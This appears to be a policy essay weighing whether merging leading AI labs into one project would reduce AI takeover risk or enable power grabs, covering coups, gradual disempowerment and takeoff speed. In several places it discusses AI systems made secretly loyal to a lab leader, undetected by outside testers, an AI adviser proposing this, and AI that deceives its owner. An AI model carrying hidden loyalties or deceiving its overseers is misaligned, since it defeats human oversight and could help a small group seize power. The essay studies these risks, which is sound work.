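Suppose each rival has an independent 40% chance of discovering a secret loyalty. The chance that at least one discovers it is 40% with one rival, 64% with two, and 78% with three. The first rival adds the most, which fits Davidson's view that two separate labs would provide much of the protection against coups. In Gan's model of racing, however, merging the last two labs reduced risk the most. If both are right, that merger would do the most to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI, but also the most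 to make a power grab easier.

A single project would also leave the army with one source of AI, so a secret loyalty could affect all its systems at once. A second supplier would help, but its systems might have to expose a plot in advance or actively resist it. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter might succeed with control of only 10% of military AI systems if the other 90% did nothing during the crisis.

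The head of a lab might hesitate because someone could find the evidence years later with a better test. Armies also use many specialised systems, so even a lab with a disloyal general-purpose model might not be able to control them all. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested that an AI system able to deceive everyone else on its owner's behalf might be deceiving its owner too. If the owner thought there was even a 5% chance of this, he might not want to risk a comfortable life by putting that AI in charge of an army.

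Davidson was not convinced, because a lab might have good evidence that its AI was loyal, and might already be selling it to the army despite some risk. He accepted that a plotter would probably have to get his AI into the army faster than his competitors, and that fear of misalignment could hold him back. The director of a single project would have no competitors, so he could wait until he felt sure of his AI.

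### Sole access to the strongest models

A small group could also gain an advantage by using AI that nobody else has, for example to plan political strategy or break into computer systems. Labs already use models internally before they release them. Dangerous abilities give labs a reason to delay release longer and to limit which employees can use the models. Forethought expects chief executives and senior officials to get around these limits, since they can demand full access. Once AI does most of the research, fewer employees will need the best models, and the leaders could end up being almost the only people with access to them.

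Some of this gap exists today, even with several labs. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Her article for Axios draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believe the models can be safely released. Some people in and around the companies are discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others are discussing whether to stop training new ones.

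Anthropic had already described one unreleased model, Model 2, in August. Anthropic's staff used it heavily for programming and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said the model was one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release, and the improvement was smaller than some earlier ones. OpenAI chose a middle course with its Astra model, which it would release widely while at first giving only trusted testers access to its strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

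Competition does not guarantee that outsiders get the best AI. Each time a lab withholds a model for safety, its leaders have AI that the public does not. Labs have good reasons to hold dangerous models back, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company is also responsible for its own use of models. None of this suggests that a lab is planning a coup.

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic each face a rival that has powerful unreleased models of its own. A merger would put both sets of models under the same leaders. Forethought argues that competition makes companies sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices. A merger would also remove that competition, so the leaders of the single project could delay releasing new models for as long as they liked.

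Delaying a model's release would matter more if AI began to improve much faster. Davidson estimated in 2025 a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. If that happened, a project that released its models four months late would be selling the public AI that was three years out of date at today's rate of progress. For comparison, OpenAI released GPT-2 about three years before ChatGPT.

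Davidson is less sure that sole access would be enough for a coup by itself. He told AXRP that the most obvious use of such access would be to get loyal AI into the army and the government. For instance, a president could ask the AI how to get Congress to approve obedient robots, while opponents had only weaker AI to help them respond.

Forethought combines all three dangers in a story about a single American project that starts in 2030. Its director, Nathan Reeves, replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He begins to fear the Pentagon will misuse the technology, and his AI adviser, which nobody else can use, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Outside testers find nothing, because no other organisation has comparable AI. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has the army's robots surround the White House and declares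 himself head of state.

### Legitimacy and temptation

At first, Reeves thinks he is keeping a dangerous technology away from people who would misuse it, and he has no wish to rule the country. Some critics of centralisation think a single AI project would be like the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which offers a similar temptation. The Ring gives its owner enormous power, and the wisest characters refuse it because they fear what it would do to them, even if they meant to use it well.

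One of the critics' objections is that a project powerful enough to take over the world would be illegitimate, because every other country and person would depend on its goodwill. They think this would be wrong even if the project treated everyone well, just as keeping a slave is wrong even if the owner is kind. They don't have the same objection to a company that gains influence by selling things people want, or to a movement that persuades people to share its values. An international project would be more legitimate than a national one, but if takeoff were fast, its governments might not have time to win their citizens' consent.

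Supporters of a single project can reply that if racing between separate labs makes human extinction more likely, it also endangers everyone without their consent. The legitimacy objection is therefore a reason to look hard for alternatives, but it does not show that several racing labs would be better.

The critics also worry that power could make the project's director behave worse. Most people behave fairly well partly because they depend on others who have about as much power as they do. A chief executive, for example, needs employees to stay and customers to buy. The director of a single project with an AI workforce might need neither, and could come to see harsh measures as necessary for safety. The job would also attract people who want power, so a trustworthy first director might be succeeded by a dangerous one.

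Courts and legislators could keep some pressure on the director. Forethought doubts that this would be enough, because it has not seen a plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its overseers.

### More labs also mean more possible plotters

With several labs, there are several leaders who might try to seize power. Suppose each leader has an independent 10% chance of trying, and an attempt has a 50% chance of success if no rival lab can help to stop it. A single project would have a 5% chance of a successful power grab. With five labs that did nothing to restrain each other, the chance of at least one successful power grab would be about 23%.

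Five labs would be as safe as one only if their rivalry cut an attempt's chance of success from 50% to about 10%. For two labs, a cut to about 25% would be enough. Rivalry might also discourage attempts, since Forethought thinks leaders may consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity. If the leaders of each of the five labs were half as likely to try as the leaders of a single project, the total risk would be the same even if 20% of their attempts succeeded.

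Rivals are most likely to provide this much protection when their AI systems are about equally capable and each can see what the others are doing. They also have to be willing to act, because the leaders of two or three labs could instead agree to share power. When these conditions hold, merging the labs would probably make a power grab more likely, even though fewer people could attempt one.

The number of possible plotters matters more if attacking is much easier than defending. If any lab could seize power before the others could respond, each extra lab would add danger and little protection, so a merger could reduce the risk. The number of labs would matter less if one were far ahead, because the others could neither seize power nor stop the leader. The country would then face much the same danger as with a single project, possibly with less government oversight.

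The argument that merging labs leaves fewer possible plotters applies only to the people who run labs. The country has one president however many labs there are, and after a merger, a president attempting a coup would have to control only one project instead of several.

Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10%, though he called the number very made up. He supposed that a coup needs perhaps two unlikely steps, each around 40% likely, which would give 16%. He then wondered whether his estimate should be higher, because either a president or a company could be responsible.

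He also thinks a very carefully designed single project could make a coup less likely than it is today, because so little now constrains the people who run the labs. But he expects the risk would be even lower with several strongly regulated labs, since they could check one another's AI as well as answer to the government.

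## How consolidation affects the gradual loss of human influence

People could lose control of their societies even if nobody attempts a coup, as companies and governments hand more of their work and decisions to AI. Consolidation increases this risk by leaving people with no other supplier to turn to, but it also reduces it by removing some of the competition that makes organisations replace people.

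### Why institutions serve people

People influence economies, states and cultures partly by voting, boycotting and striking. Kulveit and colleagues think more of this influence comes from the fact that these institutions depend on people's work, taxes, cooperation and attention. Nobody has ever seen a society without this dependence, so its effects are easy to miss.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. A customer can buy coffee because others value her work and pay her for it, and farmers and baristas supply the coffee because they want her money. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and people moved on to work that machines couldn't do. If AI could do almost any work, most people would no longer earn their income from wages, and firms would have less reason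 to make what people want. The damage could start before AI reaches that point, because firms and students have little reason to invest in skills that they expect AI to take over.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government pays for schools partly because educated workers produce more, and it avoids enraging the population that its police and soldiers come from. AI could do much of the work of soldiers and officials and generate much of the state's revenue. It could also help the state predict protests and shut them down before they had any effect, which would take away people's last resort.

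Kulveit and colleagues apply evolutionary theory to culture. Ideas and customs spread from person to person, and those that badly harm their followers tend to disappear along with them. This has limited how destructive a culture can become. The limit would weaken if AI systems wrote and spread most of what people read, because an ideology could then keep spreading after the people it ruined were gone. AI could also test far more messages than human advertisers can, and find people's weaknesses faster.

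### How losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the state made up for lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, people would depend on the state for their living at a time when it no longer needed their taxes. Similarly, a state that protected its citizens from manipulative AI content would gain more say over what they read. Giving voters more direct power over the state would help only if they still formed their opinions independently.

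Companies can also use success in one area to gain influence in another. The tobacco industry spent decades using its wealth to shape laws and attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same, then use the extra profits to pay for more lobbying.

The same connections can protect people, as when voters elect a government that restrains an industry. Kulveit and colleagues give examples of harmful influence but don't measure whether it would outweigh the helpful kind. A merger of the leading labs would probably increase harmful influence relative to helpful influence. The merged lab could be a major taxpayer, run much of the government's administration and produce much of what people read, so it would have influence in all three areas without needing allies.

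### Competition between firms and between states

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story in which competition alone removes people from the economy. Rival software companies sell tools that can do managers' jobs, and firms that don't use them fall behind. The most automated firms in construction, materials and utilities begin trading mainly with each other, too fast for human-run banks or regulators to follow. These firms sell people plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they do harm. By the time people realise that the firms' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the firms too heavily to shut them down, and the firms eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

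Critch then varies the story so that engineers lose their jobs before managers in one version, and banks keep up by automating themselves in another. The ending is the same because competition rewards whoever automates next. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends towards the same outcome regardless of who takes each step. Fixing or closing one company would not stop it, because others would take over its business. He therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as build AI systems that care about human survival. He also describes factories that build more factories until they cover the Earth, which he thinks many competing actors are more likely to create than a single actor, though a single actor could.

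A single project would not end this competition, because most of the competitors in Critch's story are customers of the AI companies. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google merged, two construction firms that bought AI from the merged lab would still try to undercut each other. Countries would still compete too. In the version with automated banks, countries with loose rules attract the automated firms and grow rich, and stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance.

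A single project, however, could slow down all its customers by refusing to sell AI that runs a firm without human supervision. No customer could then get ahead of another by dismissing its last managers. Three labs could do this only if they all agreed or the law required it, because otherwise customers would go to whichever lab still sold such AI. The refusal would last only while customers had no other supplier. With Chinese and freely available models a few months behind, a Western project might delay full automation by only months unless governments restricted those models too.

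### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare future societies with AGI to countries that depend on oil or minerals. A government that gets its revenue from natural resources has little financial reason to educate its people or keep them healthy. Economists call the result the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar but stronger effect on both states and companies, because oil runs out and extracting it still requires some workers.

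Oil wealth does not always lead governments to neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine quote research comparing Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The same research suggests that autocrats share their wealth when they fear a revolt. AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could greatly reduce that fear. Norway, the most hopeful case, has saved over $300,000 per citizen in a public fund, but it was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil.

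Drago and Laine suggest looking at where a state gets its revenue to see whether the curse is taking hold. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI labs supplied 60% of a country's revenue, citizens and other businesses would pay the remaining 40% whether there were three labs or one, so a merger wouldn't directly reduce how much the state needs its citizens. But it would make the state more dependent on each lab. Offending one of three equal labs would put a fifth of the state's revenue at risk, while offending a single merged lab would risk three-fifths. If the state owned the lab, it would have that money without bargaining with anybody, much like an oil autocracy.

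The intelligence curse can arise without a monopoly. Drago and Laine argue that competition forces firms to automate jobs, starting with the most junior, and that a state that taxes AI to pay its citizens an income could fall behind states that don't. They still reject letting one actor dominate to escape these pressures, because people would have no recourse if that actor or a successor were corrupt. They would rather spread AI widely, strengthen democratic institutions, and build defences against AI catastrophes so that there is less reason to centralise.

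In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) makes competition policy the main economic remedy. Carvalho deliberately explores an extreme outcome, in which a few AI companies absorb much of the world economy and can punish a firm or a whole country by cutting off its access. Competition authorities now mostly ask whether consumers are paying too much, but Carvalho wants them to limit how much of the economy anyone controls. That limit would apply even to the automated firms in Critch's story, which escape antitrust law because their goods are so cheap.

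Carvalho acknowledges that much of the danger would remain even under perfect competition. He also fears that, however strongly AI companies compete, elites will abandon democratic institutions once they no longer need other people, and people will stop learning skills when AI is better at everything. So he also proposes choosing some legislators by lottery, and wants other rich countries to develop their own AI so that they don't depend on America's. He expects governments to be tempted to restrict competition themselves, partly because rival labs may neglect safety, which is the first adviser's reason for merging the labs.

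### A government automates its civil service

The two effects of consolidation oppose each other when a government decides whether to replace its officials with AI. Suppose a country spends $40 billion a year on 400,000 officials, and AI can now do all their work.

If three labs competed for the contract and bid the price down to $10 billion, the government would save $30 billion a year. A single supplier could charge up to $40 billion. If it charged $35 billion, the government would save only $5 billion a year and might decide that the upheaval wasn't worth it. A monopoly's higher price could therefore slow automation at first.

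Five years after the officials leave, they have other jobs, nobody has trained replacements, and rebuilding a human civil service would cost $60 billion a year. The single supplier could now raise its price to nearly $60 billion. If there were three suppliers and moving the work between them cost $3 billion, a supplier on a one-year contract could charge at most about $13 billion before the government switched.

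Suppose a supplier worries about disempowerment and insists that human officials decide all appeals, which means keeping 50,000 officials at a cost of $5 billion. If one of three competing labs insisted on this, its offer would cost the government $15 billion in total, and it would lose the contract to a rival charging $10 billion. A single supplier could insist on it and still win the contract by cutting its price from $35 billion to $30 billion, so that the government saved as much as before.

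| | Three suppliers | One supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly price before the officials leave | $10 billion | Up to $40 billion |
| Yearly price after they have left | Up to about $13 billion | Up to about $60 billion |
| A supplier insists on human appeals | It loses the contract | It keeps the contract but earns $5 billion less |
| Ministers suspect the AI's advice is biased | They can ask another supplier's AI | They have no equally capable AI to ask |

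A single supplier can therefore hold back, which competing labs often can't, but it has good reasons not to. Holding back would cost it $5 billion a year, and the remaining officials would preserve knowledge that the government could use to rebuild its civil service. That would weaken the supplier's power to raise its price later.

The government could also require human appeals and make the rule binding on all three labs. It would then pay $15 billion in total and still have suppliers to choose from. Budget pressure or the fear of falling behind a neighbour that automates everything might stop it from doing this, and merging the labs would relieve neither. Some governments would also want to remove the officials for other reasons. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, AI systems that stay under control don't take bribes, build up power of their own or object to orders on principle. A single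 project that refused to replace the officials would be an obstacle to such a government, unless the government ran the project.

### Culture and elections with one developer

A lab's choices about how its AI talks and what it treats as reasonable affect everyone who uses it. If there were only one developer, those choices would affect nearly everyone, including people who disliked them but had no alternative. Having several labs does not guarantee variety, though, because one model's traits can spread to others through training data. Kulveit and colleagues describe "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney so widely that their accounts ended up in later models' training data, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

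Competition for attention also gives labs a reason to build AI companions that flatter people and are hard to give up. A single project could make its companions less addictive without losing customers to a more flattering rival. But if it earned money from the time people spent with them, it would still have a reason to make them addictive.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, worries that such influence could build up while democracy continues on paper. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she described a future United States that still holds elections. Parties increasingly pick their candidates using AI from big technology companies, which favours people who approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, so voters choose whoever promises the best handouts, and they are fairly content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign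 policy and investment, and shapes what people believe.

In Hadshar's account, the organisations with the best AI can act as if their workforce had grown ten or a hundred times larger, so they outmanoeuvre everyone else and their number may shrink over time. Gradual erosion can therefore end in the same concentration of power as a coup, without a merger to start it. Some of the erosion could be deliberate, and she suspects that powerful people will be trying to bring it about.

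If consolidation can result from disempowerment, merging the labs at the start would skip several steps in Hadshar's story. She is wary of putting all AI development into one institution, even an international one, and prefers a public body that contracts with several competing developers. She also wants legislators, courts and investigative journalists to have frontier AI, not just the executive. A single project could give it to them, but they would have to investigate the project using its own models.

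### Objections to the thesis

Tom Davidson doubts that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough, he argues that the convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in power. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either a catastrophe from misalignment or extreme concentration of power.

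Davidson's economic objection is that people can be rich without wages. Somebody will own the companies and data centres, AI can invest on the owners' behalf, and governments can tax anything that AI systems earn for themselves. He expects people to keep most of their influence over culture as long as they have most of the money, because they will be paying for it. But Kulveit and colleagues note that English landowners began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and political power, and still lost ground to the new industrialists. Property rights also protect owners only while the state enforces them. Davidson accepts that people who own little would lose their influence even if he is right.

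Davidson also finds it hard to see how the people at the top would lose power. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments that matter most. If their AI were truthful, it would warn them that they were losing control, and such a small group should be able to agree to stop. Defenders of the thesis answer that someone can be formally in charge and have very little power. The British government does many things in the king's name that he has almost no say in. But English kings gave up much of their power after a civil war and a revolution, so their history is weak evidence that leaders will lose control without noticing.

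Trying to build the strongest version of the thesis, Davidson imagines about 20 frontier AI companies, hundreds more that adapt their models, and several rival blocs of countries. In this scenario, the AI does not seek power, but it isn't fully honest or devoted to its users' interests. People who use it more get ahead, and they adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. There are too many competitors for anyone to stop this.

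Merging the labs would make this version less likely, since fewer leaders would have to agree. But it would do so by moving towards the outcome Davidson considers more plausible, in which a few people keep their power and everyone else loses it. Consolidation would therefore do more to prevent humanity as a whole from losing control than to prevent most people from losing it, though people outside the small group in charge might find the difference hard to notice.

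Other critics doubt that people would accept losing their influence. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that disempowerment scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out organised resistance. People act on what they expect, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. If enough workers expect AI to replace them, they may force a change of course long before it does.

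History gives this objection some support. Carvalho describes how Western governments built welfare states after the industrial revolution because they feared socialist revolutions. But those governments still needed workers and soldiers, which gave people bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take away. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed early, while a strike can still stop production. Davidson is less worried, and thinks that once a gradual problem begins, people will understand it better and have better AI to help them. That would be a good reason to wait if the early losses were easy to see and reverse, but in the civil service example the first few years look like a success.

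A single project would give protesters one clear target and legislators one organisation to regulate. It would also make a boycott nearly impossible, because customers would have no competitor to switch to.

### Handing decisions to AI

Letting AI complete a task is different from letting it govern, but the two are hard to separate in a civil service. Deciding one person's benefit claim is a task, but deciding every claim, advising ministers on the rules and drafting the next law together come close to governing. A government could get there one task at a time, which is why Kulveit and colleagues worry about handovers that nobody would describe as giving up control.

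Davidson thinks that keeping people in charge could be the worse mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. He compares letting them overrule well-aligned AI to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. His argument depends on knowing that the AI is well aligned. If people might be wrong about that, they need some way to notice and to take the decisions back. The government with three suppliers and 50,000 remaining officials could do this, though with difficulty. The one with a single supplier and no officials would first have to rely on that supplier's AI to find out whether anything was wrong.

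A merger would also let one lab's leaders set policy for everyone on which decisions people should keep. If they wanted people to keep certain decisions, they could refuse to sell AI for making them. If they favoured handing those decisions over to AI, no comparable lab would be left to offer AI designed to keep people in charge.

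## How takeoff speed changes both the benefits and the costs

Gradual disempowerment takes years, and in a fast takeoff, misaligned AI or a small group of people might take control sooner than that. Takeoff speed also determines how much of an advantage a lead gives a lab. People usually measure leads in months, but what the leading lab can do with its lead depends on how far AI advances during those months.

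### What a three-month lead is worth

If capability doubles every *d* months, a lab that is *L* months ahead is more capable than its rival by a factor of:

2^(*L*/*d*)

A developer with a three-month lead has about 1.2 times its nearest rival's capability if capability doubles every year, and 8 times if it doubles every month.

| Capability doubles every | One month ahead | Three months ahead | Seven months ahead |
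|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 times | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 2 times | 5 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 8 times | 128 times |

Capability here could mean effective compute or the amount of work a lab's AI systems can do. A lab with eight times as much of either would not necessarily be eight times as powerful.

A decisive strategic advantage requires a lead over all rivals combined, not just over the runner-up. Suppose three labs have equal compute, one is ahead, the other two are equally capable, and the capabilities of allies simply add up. The leader is more capable than the other two combined once it is more than twice as capable as each, which takes a lead of more than one doubling time. That doubling time is a year if capability doubles yearly and a month if it doubles monthly.

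Overpowering governments that have armies and nuclear weapons would take a far larger advantage. If it took a thousandfold advantage, the leader would need to be about ten doublings ahead, which is ten years at the slower speed and ten months at the faster one. Nobody knows how large the advantage would have to be, but the lead time needed to reach it is proportional to the doubling time.

Progress may not have a constant doubling time, because better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, a lab working at full speed gets only halfway along the capability scale in the first 15 months, then covers the other half in the last three. A rival that follows the same path three months later is therefore only halfway along the scale when the leader reaches the end.

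| Months since the leader's takeoff began | Leader's progress | Rival's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 0% |
| 6 | 10% | 4% |
| 12 | 29% | 18% |
| 15 | 49% | 29% |
| 18 | 100% | 49% |

The rival stays three months behind, but the gap in capability grows from 4 percentage points to 51. A regulator who tracked only the time lag would miss this change. The amount of growth depends on Gan's assumption that research is ten times as productive at the end of the scale as at the start, so a weaker feedback loop would produce a smaller final gap.

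If progress levels off after takeoff, a rival on the same path but three months behind catches up three months later, so the leader has to use its advantage before then. Three months might be enough time to break into the rival's computers and sabotage its training runs, but it is probably not enough to build a robot army, because factories take time to build however capable their designer is. A fast takeoff therefore gives the leader a bigger advantage but less time to turn it into physical power. The advantage is most likely to be decisive if the leader can use it to stop its rivals from catching up.

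### Why speed raises both the benefits and the costs of merging

The same formula applies to mistakes. Suppose a lab takes two months to notice that a model has dangerous goals, find the cause and train a safer version. If the lab keeps developing new models in the meantime, the newest will be 1.1 times as capable as the faulty one when capability doubles every year, and 4 times as capable when it doubles every month. In the second case, the fix might no longer work on the newest model.

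A lab can avoid this by pausing, but a pause uses up its lead. In Gan's baseline, three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability scale, so the halfway point is a good place to pause. Three months of safety research there would remove about 23% of the hazard at every later level. The pause still carries some danger, because the lab remains exposed to the model it has already built. A lab with a three-month lead could pause that long without falling behind, but its rival would catch up, so the lab would have to choose between doing the research and keeping its lead.

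A single project could pause for a year and still have no domestic rival. That appeals to people who worry about AI takeover, but it alarms people who worry about concentrated power. A faster takeoff makes such a pause more valuable, and it also gives more power to whoever controls the only project when development resumes.

Whether a merger is a good idea therefore depends on more than takeoff speed. It depends at least as much on whether rivals would have stayed close enough to check the leader without a merger, and on whether the merged project would slow down.

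| | The project would slow down | The project would not slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals would have stayed close | Takeover risk falls a lot, but the country loses a real check on power grabs | Takeover risk falls little, and the country loses a real check on power grabs |
| One lab would have pulled far ahead | Takeover risk falls, and the country loses little, because rivals could not have checked the leader | Little changes either way |

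A merger looks best if one lab would otherwise have left the others behind and the project would use its freedom to be careful, and worst if rivals would have kept up and the project would rush. A fast takeoff makes it more likely that one lab leaves the others behind, which weakens the second adviser's case for keeping them separate. But it also makes the decision harder to time, because a three-month lag looks harmless for most of Gan's 18 months.

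Whether rivals stay close to the leader depends partly on how discoveries spread. Researchers change jobs, labs publish some of their work, and anyone who can use a model can learn from its answers. Most of this happens at a human pace. If AI were making a month's worth of discoveries every few days, a rival that learned of each one a month late would fall much further behind than it does today. A leader could also stop selling its best models, but it would lose the revenue that pays for its chips.

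### Gan's tests at 9, 18 and 36 months

Gan repeats the race calculations for takeoffs that would last 9 to 36 months at full speed, with half of each lab's compute going to capability research. In these results, a head start helps a lab win the commercial prize by the same amount for every takeoff length.

| | 9-month takeoff | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs: compute spent on capability research | 95% | 50% | 33% |
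| Three racing labs: actual length | 7 months | 18 months | 39 months |
| Three racing labs: chance of catastrophe | 77% | 75% | 66% |
| Common rule: actual length | 63 months | 69 months | 84 months |
| Common rule: chance of catastrophe | 10% | 6% | 4% |

The labs race hardest when takeoff is short. When the same total danger falls within nine months instead of 18, each month with dangerous models is riskier. For each month of delay, the harm from the extra exposure rises from 2.6% to 6.4%, while the benefit of the extra safety research stays at about 11%. This makes delay worth less to a racing lab, so it uses every chip it can to go faster.

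As in the baseline, a single lab would choose the same pace as labs under a common rule. In the nine-month case, that pace would require its leaders to spend more than five years on something they could finish in nine months. Their incentive to go faster would be getting the most powerful technology in the world within a year.

Merging all three labs into one would cut the risk by 67 percentage points in the nine-month case, 69 in the baseline and 62 in the 36-month case. In these estimates, consolidation helps about as much in a slow takeoff as in a fast one. But Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed in every case, so the test covers how speed affects the labs' incentives and leaves out any other way a slower takeoff might be safer. If the extra time lowered the full-speed risk to 25%, a merger would have much less risk to remove.

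### Slow takeoff and entrenchment

A slower takeoff would probably be safer. Small failures would have time to happen before large ones, and labs could study them. Laws would also be less likely to be outdated when they took effect. If a legislature needed 18 months to pass a law after an accident and AI capability doubled every year, AI would be nearly three times as capable when the law took effect, and the law might still fit. If capability doubled every month, it would have doubled 18 times by then. A merger adds less safety when laws and safety standards can do more to make separate labs careful.

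The harms of a merger don't shrink in the same way, because a single project has years to entrench itself. A lead over active rivals stays roughly constant if they follow the same path. After a merger, nobody else in the country trains frontier models, so outsiders keep falling further behind. If they stopped learning altogether, they would be three years behind after three years. At a yearly doubling, that is a factor of 8, the same as a three-month lead at a monthly doubling. Open models and foreign labs would narrow the gap, but the project would have had those three years to become the government's only supplier and a large source of its revenue.

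A slow takeoff might also give one lab a decisive advantage without a merger. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads AI Futures, argued this in a 2019 forum post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He assumed that AI would resemble the industrial revolution but move 10 to 100 times faster. In that revolution, a country whose technology was 30 years ahead could probably have conquered everyone else. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead would be about four months to three years, which one project might well have. Kokotajlo put the chance that some project would gain this ability at 30% or more.

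Kokotajlo was answering people who expected the followers to stay only slightly weaker than the leader. They argued that ideas spread through trade and theft, and that weaker rivals can form a coalition against the strongest. He replied that a leader could hoard its discoveries. He later wrote that one of the post's key arguments was flawed, though he did not entirely give up its conclusion. The comparison with history also has a weakness. If AI speeds up invention a hundredfold, it may also help rivals copy and rediscover things much faster, so the leads that labs have could shrink along with the leads they need.

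Gan's model partly supports Kokotajlo, because a takeoff that is slow on average can still end quickly. Under the same equations, a rival three months behind in a 36-month takeoff would be only 58% of the way through when the leader finished. A country could have two and a half fairly calm years before the few months that mattered most. An arrangement that worked in the calm years, such as three labs checking each other, might fail at the end unless the leader had to share its progress.

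### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

People who follow the field closely disagree about how fast takeoff will be. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automating AI research, describes this split. Some observers think full automation is on its way and could cause rapid acceleration, while others see AI as one more software tool for researchers. Evidence from 2026 favours the first group, though it comes mainly from one company.

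*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, which evaluates frontier models, spent 11 weeks between August and October examining whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR studied internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other labs' models.

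METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. The assessment adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace. The trend becomes clear once unreleased models are included. This is a problem for any plan that relies on governments or rival labs stepping in when they see takeoff begin. METR's tests of public models have a similar problem, because *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty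 and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers, and Cotra (2026) calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

AI capability grows through more compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better algorithms require researchers' time and experiments, and experiments need chips. If researchers' time and experiments matter equally, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast, which is the square of the required speed-up in algorithms. They also use up the easy ideas sooner, so their speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the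 new pace.

Cotra's best guess is that researchers at Anthropic now work about ten times as fast, close to the 12 times that staff informally report. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

A twofold speed-up would not make a small lead decisive by itself. If capability had been doubling every year and now doubles every six months, a three-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as its rival, instead of 1.2 times. A small lead is more likely to become decisive if the speed-up keeps growing. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop that growth over the next year, according to Lorica, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A new technique can also raise the pace once without starting a feedback loop. For example, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress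 on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

Labs may also be slow to recognise what is happening inside them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A warning that comes a few months late matters little if the doubling time is a year, but a great deal if it is a month.

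By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research. It found that AI was automating some parts of the research while people remained involved. Decrypt reported the same month that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them.

At the end of November, however, Google DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said Gemini had recovered partly because of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors. DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) contrasts this with a research firm's judgment in August that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab.

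Both statements can be true if AI helped with important parts of the work without changing the overall pace, or if the pace changed after the October report. A lab chief has reasons to sound confident about a comeback, so the safety report is probably more reliable for the period it covers.

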